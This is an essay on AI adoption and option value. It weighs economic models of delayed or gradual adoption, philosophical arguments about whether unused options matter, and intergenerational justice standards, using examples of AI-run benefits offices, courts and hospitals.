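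Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that learning favours flexibility more widely than Epstein believed, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, learning favours flexibility whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The benefits office meets this condition, because finding out that the software is bad is of little use once the caseworkers have gone. But a public computing centre may be more like Epstein's machines. If AI turns out to be very useful for public research, a country that already has chips and trained engineers can act on that discovery, while one that kept its money may have to wait years.

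Delay can also make one irreversible loss less likely and another more likely. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and a country cannot recover money it has spent on equipment to reduce emissions. Charles Kolstad modelled both problems in the 1990s and found that the sunk investment had the stronger effect, which favoured slightly weaker controls at first. A country that has emitted too much can usually make up for it by emitting less later. In his models, the irreversibility of emissions matters only if the country would later want to push emissions below zero. This reasoning is much less reassuring if warming could pass a threshold and cause a change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, that later cuts would not reverse.

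For AI, this means comparing how well people could correct each mistake. If the benefits office keeps its caseworkers for a year and then finds it did not need them, it has missed out on a year's savings but can still close the service. A developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake at all. Expensive rules may fall in between, because the government can repeal them but a company that has rebuilt its data centres to comply will not get its money back.

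### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models of AI adoption give nearly opposite advice. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to go back. The longer society goes without such a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming. Leaving out some detail, a sector should adopt the technology once

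gain from using it now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore adopt the new technology first. In their illustration, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with damage worth one to five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

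In this model, sectors should adopt a more capable technology more slowly, partly because it does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small. The delays are long partly because both technologies are equally good in the first year, so a sector loses nothing at that point by waiting. If AI already does a job much better, the sector should adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution because nobody knows the right values for most of these figures.

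Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it. If they can reverse adoption, this is a reason to adopt faster, so that they find any harms sooner and can stop. If they cannot reverse it, a government that would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold back somewhat. But a government that would otherwise have refused AI may do better to adopt some, because good news would let it adopt more.

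Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about where the information comes from. They assume it arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI, even if none do, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans replies that researchers in a laboratory may detect direct effects but miss what happens as people adapt. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn.

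Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the forest. They thought environmental decisions were usually like the forest example. Even when only development can provide the information, they added, a lot depends on how much development is needed.

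The benefits office shows how much. Suppose it can close part of the manual service first, with savings and losses in proportion.

| How the office learns whether the software copes | Best share to close first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | None | 24 |
| By closing any part of the service, with a tenth as the smallest practical trial | One tenth | 23 |
| By closing part of the service, with a chance of learning equal to the share closed | Three quarters | 15.25 |
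| It cannot learn in time | All | 14 |

Learning by use therefore justifies a large irreversible step only if a small trial would reveal little. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. His recommendation is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption than one would expect from the models.

The office could also use AI without giving up the alternative. It could run the software on every claim and learn from using it, while caseworkers still decide a sample. Z.ai did something similar when it offered GLM-5.3 as a service before publishing the weights. However, some harms will appear only after the alternative is gone. For example, a supplier may not raise its price until its customers have no way to leave.

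*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and recommends an adaptive speed limit. A regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology given what it knows so far, forbids companies to go faster but lets them go slower, and revises the limit as evidence comes in. The paper assumes that a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is less cautious than society would want, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it captures more of the gains. If even such a company chooses to slow down, it has probably seen a good reason to, and the regulator loses nothing by letting it.

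One proof shows that no policy gives a regulator a better worst-case guarantee than a cap on a technology's scale, whatever the company privately learns. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, which matters because companies would otherwise try to influence the next rule. But the proof requires a regulator that can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. A government could do this more easily for the number of court cases that AI decides than for copies of a published model.

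### The cost of waiting

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a rule against taking risks gives no guidance when every option is risky, since forbidding a technology can also expose people to harm. One of his examples is a regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market until it has more evidence. The delay protects patients if the drug is harmful, but deprives them of a treatment if it works. He applied the point to irreversible harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Sunstein supports making sacrifices to keep options open in some cases, but he insists on also counting any irreversible losses the precaution causes.

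Death is the clearest irreversible loss. Waiting costs the benefits office money, which it may later make up. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure the loss from delay in output. But if a hospital waits a year for an AI tool that would have found cancers earlier, the patients who die that year gain nothing when it arrives.

Suppose a tool would save 100 lives in the coming year, but there is a one in ten chance that relying on it will later lead to a disaster from which hospitals cannot escape. Waiting a year would reveal whether it will. On average, waiting saves lives only if the disaster would kill over 1,000 more people than the tool would save after the first year. Some disasters could be that large, and some tools would save far fewer than 100 people. But a government that recommends waiting should make this comparison openly and count the patients who will die because of the delay.

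An institution can often reduce the harm caused by waiting and still learn what it was waiting to find out. During the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration let some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs while trials continued. A health service could similarly use an AI tool where there are no specialists and keep its radiologists in practice elsewhere. It would then put off closing training places without making patients wait for the tool.

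Quasi-option value says nothing about whether people value having a choice for its own sake. It does tell a decision-maker what to find out before recommending delay:

- **What will we learn?** It must be something that could change the decision. If the office would close the service whatever it discovered, waiting has no quasi-option value.
- **When will we know?** The answer has to arrive while the alternative still exists. A ten-year study of AI in radiology will come too late if most of the remaining radiologists retire in eight.
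- **Who will learn it?** A supplier may discover faults and keep quiet about them, and if every country waits for another to try a system first, nobody learns anything. Whoever gets the information also needs the power to act on it, which Michigan's judges lacked when they first noticed false findings of fraud.
- **What will waiting cost, and who will pay?** The bill should include lost savings, treatment that patients do not get and money sunk in the precaution itself. The people who pay may be dead before anyone benefits from the delay.

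## Whether options matter apart from the outcomes they enable

Suppose the benefits office keeps its caseworkers for thirty years and the software never fails. Keeping them may still have been prudent, as it is prudent to insure a house that never burns down. But if everyone's life would have gone the same way without them, it is hard to say what the public got for its money other than protection against a failure that didn't happen.

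### Two countries with identical lives

Standard economic theory implies that the public got nothing more. In the lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) describes a consumer who buys the best goods she can afford. If everything else she could have bought disappears from the shops, she is just as well off on this theory, because she would have bought the same things anyway. By the same reasoning, an alternative that no later generation takes adds nothing if those generations live equally well without it.

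An alternative can affect people's lives even if nobody takes it. A supplier may keep its prices down because its customers could leave, and some patients sleep better knowing that they could see a human doctor. These effects are outcomes too, so someone who cares only about outcomes can count them. A fair test of whether only outcomes matter therefore has to exclude them.

Imagine that a century from now, AI decides every court case in two countries, Arden and Bray. Their people have the same friendships, incomes and verdicts, and are equally happy. The only difference is that a neighbouring country would lend Arden human judges if Arden asked, while nobody would lend any to Bray. No one in either country ever wants a human judge or thinks about the matter.

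Many people will feel that Arden is still slightly better off. Someone who cares only about outcomes can explain this feeling away, because it comes from our experience of real countries, where nobody can promise that the courts will never fail. If Arden had to pay its neighbour even £1 a year for the offer, it would be worse off than Bray.

John Locke described a man carried, fast asleep, into a locked room. He wakes to find someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. The dispute is over whether being unable to leave makes his afternoon any worse. Sen separates how much freedom people have from how much it contributes to their well-being, so Bray can have less freedom than Arden without its people being worse off.

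### Options that harm the people who have them

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned whether extra options are harmless in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of class notes, he was attacking the natural assumption that people can ignore options they don't want. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, identifies several drawbacks of choice in Dworkin's essay. Choosing takes time and effort, and people who could have chosen otherwise have to answer for the result. Removing an option can also protect people from harming themselves.

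Having a choice can leave people worse off, because others may hold them responsible for the result. A student at Pomona College pointed out that once people see having a child as the parents' choice, society can more easily leave the parents to bear the consequences. Similarly, if patients can ask for a radiologist to check an AI's reading of their scan and the AI misses a tumour, the hospital may blame the patients who did not ask.

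In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that having an option can harm even someone who would use it wisely. A night cashier is safer if he cannot open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. *Authenticity and Enhancement*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, recounts Velleman's example of duelling. Where duels are legal, a man may be better off accepting a challenge than losing face, but he would be best off if nobody could challenge him. Velleman's main concern is euthanasia. A patient with a right to die can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel obliged to justify choosing to live.

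These examples disprove the claim that more choice is always better, but they don't show that more choice is usually harmful. Schmidt cites an analysis of 50 experiments by Scheibehenne and colleagues, in which the average effect of more options was almost zero. More choice helped in some experiments and hurt in others. A later review by Chernev and colleagues linked the harm to conditions such as time pressure and people not knowing what they want. Most of this research concerns shopping and measures short-term effects, so we can learn little from it about how a country would fare with a choice of courts.

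### Whether only valuable options count

In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Britain's traffic lights probably blocked more actions each day than Albania's ban did. Hardly anyone would call Albania the freer country, which suggests that we care about particular freedoms, such as freedom of worship, and not about the total amount of freedom.

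Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald) and Will Kymlicka drew this conclusion, arguing that once we have valued each particular freedom, talk of freedom overall adds nothing. Gianfranco Pellegrino accepts that some actions are valuable only if people do them freely, but he says the freedom adds no value of its own. A forced prayer may be worthless, for example, but on his account all the value of a free prayer still lies in the praying.

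This view is convincing about priorities, since a trustee has far more reason to preserve human courts than a fiftieth brand of bottled water. It may also be demanding, because Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that even an adequate range of options is considerably harder to provide than people commonly think. But to protect only the valuable options, a trustee must know which ones they are, and he can only guess which options will be valuable to people born in 2100.

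### People who never miss the option

Nobody born in Bray has ever seen a human judge, so nobody there misses one. This seems to support the outcome-only view, but people can also learn not to want what they cannot have. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Sen describes a disabled man who has accepted his condition and enjoys small mercies. His contentment does not show that he can move about freely. Elsewhere Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. There was little reason to think that the widows were healthier.

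This is a good reason not to measure lives by how satisfied people are, but a much weaker reason to think that unused options matter. Illness is a bad outcome whether or not anyone complains about it. Someone who judges outcomes by health, knowledge and fair treatment can agree with Sen about the widows and still see nothing wrong in Bray, where people have all of these.

Some preferences that have changed with circumstances are harmless. Few people today long to travel by stagecoach, and we don't suspect them of hiding their disappointment. A more telling test is whether people would want the lost option if they had tried it. Arden could run this test by borrowing a few judges, but Bray could not, so when it lost the option it also lost a way to check whether its contentment is justified.

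Keeping an option open does not correct every adaptive preference. In *Liberalism and Positive Freedom*, Christman describes a woman who could lead an independent life but stays with an oppressive husband because she still has the desires she was taught. She already has the option, as do the residents whose AI tutors taught them to distrust human judges.

### Not knowing which options will matter

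In *The Independent Value of Freedom* (1995), the philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes two ways freedom can be valuable. The freedom to see a doctor has *specific value* because seeing a doctor is useful. Freedom also has *non-specific value*, which does not depend on what any particular option is good for. Carter compares freedom to money, which we want partly for purposes we cannot name yet.

The economist Friedrich Hayek called all institutions of freedom adaptations to ignorance, in a passage republished by FEE, an American foundation that promotes free markets. Schmidt adds that people tend to underestimate how much they will change, so they have more reason than they realise to avoid permanent commitments. He also argues that people can learn from others who live differently, so an option few people take may still benefit everyone else.

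In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), Carter says that overall freedom must be measured without regard to the value of the particular options, a possibility he thinks Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka overlooked. Schmidt and the philosopher Matthew Kramer prefer a mixed measure in which every option counts but better ones count for more. Carter objects that this confuses the amount of freedom with the value of particular freedoms.

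The mixed measure is more useful to a trustee with a limited budget because it can give extra weight to what Schmidt, following Carter, calls *fecund* options, which lead to many others. The ability to train judges is an example, because people could use it to rebuild ordinary courts or to staff a kind of tribunal nobody has thought of yet.

Carter's argument is the best general reason to keep options open. Calculating the gain from waiting requires a list of things we might learn, whereas his argument also covers needs that nobody has foreseen. But it doesn't show that Arden is better off than Bray. Savings are valuable to someone who may fall ill, but that reason for having them disappears if we know she will never need them. We have assumed that Arden will never want human judges, so its people are not ignorant in the way the argument requires.

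### Fasting and starving

Sen replies that the two countries' lives may not be identical. Someone fasting and someone starving may eat equally little, but only someone who could eat can fast. If the food runs out, the person who was fasting has lost something, even though he wasn't going to eat it.

Sen writes *x/S* for choosing *x* from a set of options *S*. If the set shrinks to *T*, the person may still end up with *x*, but he has now done *x/T*. The smaller set can also change his decision. Sen might prefer *The Times* to other newspapers, but if the government banned the others, he might refuse to read it. Similarly, villagers who farm by hand because they believe in it are doing something different from villagers who farm by hand because they cannot get a tractor.

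This directly answers the claim that an option nobody takes adds nothing, but it covers only some activities. Fasting depends on turning food down, while drinking a glass of water is much the same however many other drinks are in the kitchen. The answer is also weak in the strict version of the test, because the people of Arden never think about human judges and so can hardly be said to turn them down.

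G. A. Cohen accused Sen of having an "athletic" image of the person, in which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of it. Pettit (2001) defends Sen against this charge in *Capability and Freedom*. Cohen is right that a baby benefits from clean water without choosing anything, but Sen can accept this because he claims only that choosing is one valuable part of life.

A more serious difficulty is that Sen's reasoning also supports Velleman. If alternatives change the character of what people do, a new one can change it for the worse. A daughter may look after her elderly father at home as a matter of course. Once a cheap care robot is available, she is doing it by choice, and her father may start to feel that he has to deserve her care. Sen's notation can represent this change, but we still have to decide whether it is an improvement.

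### Governing themselves

Another reply is that people govern themselves only if they can refuse what they are offered. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Schmidt cites, argues that agency requires being able to reject options. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known reason to doubt this. Suppose a man makes a decision for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have stepped in if he had been about to decide otherwise. He seems fully responsible for the decision even though he could not have made a different one. Perhaps Bray is likewise responsible for its courts if its people sincerely approve of them.

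Republican philosophers, such as Pettit, would still object to Bray's position. They think people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. Whoever controls Bray's courts may have this kind of power. Carter replies that if unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, the republican theory is no different from ordinary liberalism, and if the mere possibility of interference is enough, virtually everyone is unfree. Someone who cares only about outcomes could also accept the first version, because the chance of interference is a risk like any other.

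In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon gives a reason to value options that does not depend on what anyone chooses. A gym tells a former member to collect his equipment and throws it away when he doesn't. Although he never agreed to lose it, the gym can justify itself to him because he had the chance to prevent the loss.

Arden's government could give a similar answer to a defendant who objects to AI judges, by pointing out that the country could have had human judges but did not ask for them. Bray's government could not say this, so Arden can justify its courts to the people who live under them in a way that Bray cannot, even though the verdicts are the same. This is probably the best reason to think that Arden is better off, and it fits the earlier point that leaving a law in place shows consent only if people could feasibly repeal it. However, the gym had to notify its member,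 and Arden's government likewise can't fairly rely on the neighbour's offer if nobody in Arden has heard about it.

### What a trustee may decide

Trust law does not judge trustees by results alone. If a trustee buys trust property for himself without permission, the beneficiaries can normally have the sale cancelled, even if he paid a fair price and they lost nothing. The rule exists partly because a dishonest trustee could easily hide an unfair price, but it also reflects the limits of his authority. On this view, a generation that permanently abolishes human courts takes a decision that belonged to its successors, even if they would have decided the same way.

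Trustees make many decisions for their beneficiaries, so this argument does not rule out every choice that affects later people. It applies best to decisions that can wait. A government has to choose a route for a new railway now, but it rarely has to decide now to stop training judges permanently.

The argument also doesn't support handing on as many options as possible. Rawls, whose thought experiment Brown Weiss adapted, imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own aims. He thought they would want the most extensive liberty for everyone. In the notes from Pomona College, Gerald Dworkin objects that they cannot know they would want that much liberty, because most of us want less. We want laws against pollution, for instance, and many people want restrictions on drugs.

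When a trustee is unsure whether successors will want something, respect for their authority is a reason to risk the mistake they could correct. The trustee should therefore keep human courts but withhold the weights of a dangerous model, even though publishing them would give people an extra option today.

### Options that nobody will be able to use

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, disagree about how much use later generations would make of their options. The debate began over human extinction. According to one argument, if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilisation going for now, because later people will know more and can still end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

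*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and act together. If they had both, their world would probably not be so terrible. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis, reaches a similar conclusion and credits earlier work by Brauner and Grosse-Holz.

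The same problem affects smaller options. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a country's AI courts turn out well, which is worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance that they turn out badly, which is worth −200. If they turn out badly but the country goes back to human judges, the result is worth 0. If the country can't go back, the AI courts are worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average.

Now suppose the country keeps some human judges. Its people would be able and willing to use them in every future where the AI courts work well, but in only one in ten of the futures where they work badly, because the usual cause is a corrupt government that controls the courts. Over all futures, they could go back 64 per cent of the time. A planner who used this average would value the AI courts at 60 − (0.4 × 0.36 × 200), or about 31. The correct value is

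60 − (0.4 × 0.9 × 200) = −12.

The fallback improves the result by only 8, and the courts are still not worth having. The option's value depends on how often people could use it in the futures where they need it.

The objection is strongest when a whole society would have to act together against its rulers. It is weaker when things go wrong by mistake, as in Michigan, where the agency eventually put people back in charge of fraud decisions. Options that a few people can use without official permission, such as running a downloaded model, are also more likely to survive a bad government. The objection is also a reason for trustees to protect elections, a free press and independent courts, which help people find out what is wrong and do something about it, before spending money on fallbacks.

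Some defenders of option value say that survival preserves people's agency, whatever happens to their welfare. Their critics answer that agency is worth preserving only if people will use it well. Someone who values self-government for its own sake can reject this answer, but still has to accept that an alternative nobody can take up is not a feasible option.

### Where the two views part

People who value options only for the outcomes they enable can still support many of the proposals for conserving them. If the risk of failure is large enough, they can justify paying for a second supplier or for keeping caseworkers in practice. The disagreement is over whether to keep such options when these benefits don't cover the cost.

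Suppose a small corps of human judges costs £2 million a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the country will need them, in which case they would prevent £150 million of harm. The expected benefit is £1.5 million a year, so someone who values only outcomes would let them go. Someone who also values the choice itself should keep them if having it is worth at least £500,000 a year, or 10p a head in a country of five million. If the judges cost £20 million a year, having the choice would have to be worth at least £18.5 million. The replies given here support only a modest value for choice itself, which would not justify spending that much when a hospital could have used the money for its patients.

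Schmidt has argued that taking away an option reduces people's freedom more than withholding an equivalent one they never had. If so, closing the last human court would reduce freedom more than delaying a new AI service of equal value, whereas the two would count the same if only outcomes mattered. It is unclear how this applies to people born after the closure, who never had the option themselves, although their country did.

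The views differ most when the present generation is confident that it is right. Suppose decades of evidence showed that AI judges were fairer than human ones, with no sign that this would change. On an outcome-only view, the legislature should abolish the last training places for human judges if doing so saved money. On the trustee's view, it could send every case to the AI courts but should keep a few training places. Its successors would have the same evidence and could abolish those places if they reached the same conclusion.

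## How much choice one generation owes the next

A country can keep a few training places for judges cheaply. Keeping a backup for everything AI takes over would cost far more, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, which give different answers in the following case.

Suppose that in 2080 a country's people have twice today's income after inflation. Their hospitals, courts and power grid work well, but all three run on AI from two firms, and nobody in the country could run them without it. Did earlier generations leave these people enough?

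### Replacing what a generation uses up

The economist Robert Solow argued in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992) that we must conserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being", not any particular thing. On this view, a generation may use up oil or let a skill die out if it leaves something else of equal value. Solow counted machinery, natural resources, knowledge and skills as parts of the same inheritance.

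Solow took a practical rule from the economist John Hartwick. If copper sells for £8,000 a tonne and it costs £5,000 to extract one more tonne, the country should invest the remaining £3,000. Its factories or schools then gain as much value as its mines lose. By the same rule, a country that stops training judges would owe its successors an investment worth as much as the lost skill, and their doubled income suggests that it has made that investment. Even regular AI breakdowns might not change this. If the AI failed one year in ten and income that year fell to a fifth of ours, average income would still be 82 per cent higher than ours.

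But Solow wanted every generation to be able to live as well as its predecessors, so a high income in 2080 is not enough if it cannot last. Wolf, in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law*, retells Talbot Page's story about a project that would triple national output every year until 2180 and then make the sun explode. Solow also admitted that valuing assets for the distant future involves guesswork, and nobody knows how valuable a judge who can work without AI will be in 2080.

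His standard also leaves out some things people value besides their standard of living. In *Why We Should Preserve the Spotted Owl*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Sen asks whether effective citizenship is part of what we should sustain. The people of 2080 may be rich and still have very little say in how their courts work.

### A comparable range of options

Brown Weiss would object to the inheritance of 2080 despite the higher income. Her standard is diversity comparable to what earlier generations had, and a country that depends on two firms for three essential services falls well short. She would allow AI in all three if people still had other workable ways to run them. According to *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (Barresi, 1997), she also gives each generation a duty to repair damage that earlier ones failed to prevent. People in 2050 who noticed the dependence would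 therefore have to start reducing it, even if they had not caused it.

In *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, the lawyer Jeffrey Gaba (2003) doubts that the idea of a trust can settle such questions. He points out that a trustee follows the purposes of whoever set up the trust, and nobody set up this one. Trustees can generally sell particular assets when that is prudent, so they might reasonably exchange human skills for software. But Gaba also notes that trustees normally have to diversify, and two AI suppliers provide very little diversification.

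The political philosopher Brian Barry defended a standard of equal opportunity between generations. *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a lecturer's outline of his paper, summarizes his reasoning. He rejected the standard of leaving successors as able to satisfy their wants as we are, because people might learn to be happy with astroturf, plastic trees and electronic birds, and he thought something horrible would then have happened to them. He also rejected securing good lives as we conceive them, because successors should form their own ideas of a good life. He concluded that we owe successors conditions that can support a wide range of such ideas, and the means to meet vital interests such as health care and education. Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, earlier contrasted an approach based on opportunity with one based on each generation's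 total well-being.

Doubled income would support many ways of life, but it would not provide human judges if no one knew how to do the job. Barry would probably find the inheritance unjust if it left people a narrower range of good lives than we have. He held people responsible for the results of their own choices, but the people of 2080 did not choose to depend on two firms.

Bryan Norton, an environmental philosopher, criticised Solow for treating what we owe future generations as a single quantity. He thought communities should decide together which particular things to protect for their successors, such as a forest or a clean river. If our country had listed the ability to run a hospital without AI, doubled income would not excuse losing it, but if it had listed only human courts, its successors would have no complaint about the hospitals. It is easy to check whether a country has met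 this standard, but successors depend on the people who wrote the list having chosen well.

### Just institutions and a sufficient minimum

Rawls thought earlier generations should save until they have established just institutions and a society in which everyone can have a worthwhile life. After that, as Wolf explains, they need only maintain what they have and use nonrenewable resources carefully. Rawls would care whether the people of 2080 had equal rights and fair courts and could keep them, and the doubled income would matter little to him. AI courts might pass this test if the law firmly controlled the firms that supplied them, but not if a firm could shut down the courts to avoid losing a case.

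Rawls later suggested that meeting basic needs might come before even equal liberties, because people cannot make much use of their rights without food or medical care. Wolf builds on this to argue that institutions must not leave later generations less able to meet their needs than earlier ones were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a similar worry, that one generation might leave its successors without an adequate range of options.

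If one generation owes the next only a sufficient minimum, a country can acceptably lose many options, including human courts if AI courts protect people's basic interests. But this standard can still impose strict requirements for backups. A rich country whose hospitals cannot treat emergencies when a supplier fails may meet its people's needs less securely than a poorer one whose nurses can keep treating patients.

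### A child's right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Adults can take away a child's choice of religion or career before the child is old enough to make it. One of his examples was Amish families in the United States who wanted to end their children's schooling at about fourteen. He worried that an education suited to only one way of life would permanently close off the others.

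Future generations, like children, cannot yet object to what we do. But parents know roughly when a child will grow up, and can then let the child decide which options to close. New people are always being born, so if we had to keep every option open until our successors could decide, no generation would ever be allowed to choose anything.

In another way, the analogy understates the problem. A young man who leaves an Amish community can still train as an engineer, because other people have kept engineering going. A country that has lost its engineers can recover the same way only if other countries still have engineers.

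The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that parents cannot keep every option open, since a child who tries a bit of everything may never become good at anything. Likewise, a country that keeps a weak version of every profession may end up good at none of them. Feinberg's argument gives us a reason to prepare our successors for more than one way of life, but it does not oblige us to leave them as many as possible.

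### Whether AI can replace the people who check it

Most of the disagreement about 2080 is over substitution. Solow assumed that people can always replace a scarce resource with more labour, equipment or renewable resources, though at a rising cost. Without this assumption, he said, an economy might be like a watch that can be wound only once. Someone who extends the assumption to skills will treat AI as a replacement for judges, nurses and engineers, while someone who rejects it will say that doubled income cannot make up for losing their skills.

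The best reason to think some human skills are irreplaceable is that people need them to notice when AI goes wrong. Suppose AI courts decide 100,000 cases and get 2,000 wrong. A second AI system makes the same mistake in 60 per cent of those 2,000 cases and catches 90 per cent of the other errors, so it finds 720 and leaves 1,280. Human reviewers who catch only half of all the errors would leave 1,000. They correct more mistakes because they can catch some that both AI systems make. The difference would hardly show in a country's income, since a wrong verdict does not usually make the economy smaller.

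Human reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 98,000 correct verdicts, they add 1,960 errors, bringing the total to 2,960. The best chess players can no longer improve on a chess program by overruling it, and judges might one day be in the same position. Perhaps a very different kind of AI could check the verdicts instead. People have also long been unable to do without some things, such as electricity in large hospitals.

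How far AI can replace people depends partly on how easily people can see failures. Anyone can tell when the power is off, although engineers need skill to restart the grid. Hospitals can learn from which patients recover, but this takes time, and doctors may disagree about why a patient did or didn't recover. Later events may never show whether a court's verdict was right, so the main check is often another person's judgement. The case for keeping human skill is therefore strongest in the courts. On the grid, a small crew that practises restarting it by hand might be enough.

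Even if the two firms' AI were a perfect substitute for human skill, the country would be renting it, and the firms could raise the rent. A government that could run suitable models itself would have a much better claim to have replaced what the country lost.

### Comparing what AI adds with what it removes

Every decision closes some options, so a duty never to close any would forbid almost everything. Solow rightly said that we cannot leave the world exactly as we found it and do not want to. The duty therefore has to focus on losses that are hard to reverse.

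AI also opens options that earlier people lacked. People in a village that has never had a doctor might get a diagnosis within minutes, and someone born there in 2080 may much prefer her options to ours. We can identify who loses by asking whether anyone's best option has got worse, but that does not settle what to do when a few people lose and many gain.

One way to compare gains with losses is to adapt Hartwick's rule. A government could treat the savings from automating a service like the profits of a mine, and spend part of them on keeping or replacing what people are losing:

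1. It would first protect whatever people would need to meet their basic needs, or to correct their institutions, if the AI failed.
2. For any other loss, it would look for a new option that serves the same people and the same purpose at least as well.
3. If it found none, it would compare the cost of keeping the old option with the savings from automating that service.

If automation saves the courts £500 million a year and a corps of human judges costs £20 million, the country can keep the judges and still have 96 per cent of the savings. If maintaining an old paper tax register would take £450 million of the same savings, and nobody needs it in an emergency, the government should stop maintaining it.

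Solow might reply that the government would do more for future generations by spending the £20 million on medical research. That is a fair objection to protecting options people merely like, but it is weaker when the option is a skill they need to check whether the AI is working. People will still disagree about what belongs in the first step. They should agree more easily that a country with twice our income can afford some backups, since spending 1 per cent of that income on them would still leave its people 98 per cent richer than we are.

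### Whether the living have a reason to comply

A standard will do little for future generations if people alive now have no reason to follow it. Barresi thought this was the main gap in Brown Weiss's proposal. She appealed to the world's religious and legal traditions, but he saw little sign that Western traditions had restrained Western countries. He also argued that a contract between generations would not be valid in Western law, because people who do not yet exist cannot agree to anything, and that rights belonging to a whole generation fitted badly with the Western tradition of individual rights.

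Barresi preferred to start from biology. In his view, evolution has made us care about our descendants and relatives, though less the more distant they are. He proposed that the living members of each country promise one another to use the Earth sustainably. Later generations would be third-party beneficiaries, meaning people who gain from a contract between others.

In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), Brown Weiss answered that she and Barresi had reached similar conclusions by different paths. She found biology an uncertain foundation, because humans could lose their concern for the future and give way to another species. She also expected developing countries to cause more of the damage in future, so she thought the principle had to make sense in African and Asian traditions too, where a contract between individuals might have less appeal. She still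 held that future generations have rights as a class, which their members acquire individually at birth. She pointed out that in 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court had let 42 children sue over logging on behalf of themselves and later generations.

Barresi (1998), in *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, replied that each country could write its own version of the contract and include group rights if it wished. He also thought that concern for offspring was too basic a product of evolution to disappear.

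Barresi's contract has the advantage that living people could enforce it against one another. But people who make a promise can usually release each other from it, and nobody born in 2080 could object if they did. Family feeling is also little help over long periods, because a descendant seven generations later has less than 1 per cent of a person's genes on average, compared with half for a child. Barresi also relies on contracts within countries, which suit AI poorly because both firms in our example might be foreign. Brown Weiss's approach avoids these problems, but it requires somebody to speak for people who cannot say what they want.

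### What each standard costs the living

All these standards leave people today free to pursue many of their own aims, but they limit sacrifice in different ways.

| Standard | What people today must do | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Equal productive capacity | Invest enough to replace what they use up | They may consume the rest |
| Comparable diversity | Keep or replace the variety they inherited | It should not demand great sacrifices |
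| A wide range of good lives | Leave as good an opportunity as they had | They need not impoverish themselves to support a larger population |
| Specific options | Protect what the community has listed | Norton would stop where the cost became unbearable |
| Just institutions | Save until their institutions are just | After that, they need only maintain what they have |
| A sufficient minimum | Secure later people's basic needs | They owe nothing more once those needs are secure |

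Barry thought there was no risk that we would do more for the future than justice requires. He was writing about the environment, where rich countries had done very little. The risk is more serious if the people who benefit will be twice as rich as the people who pay.

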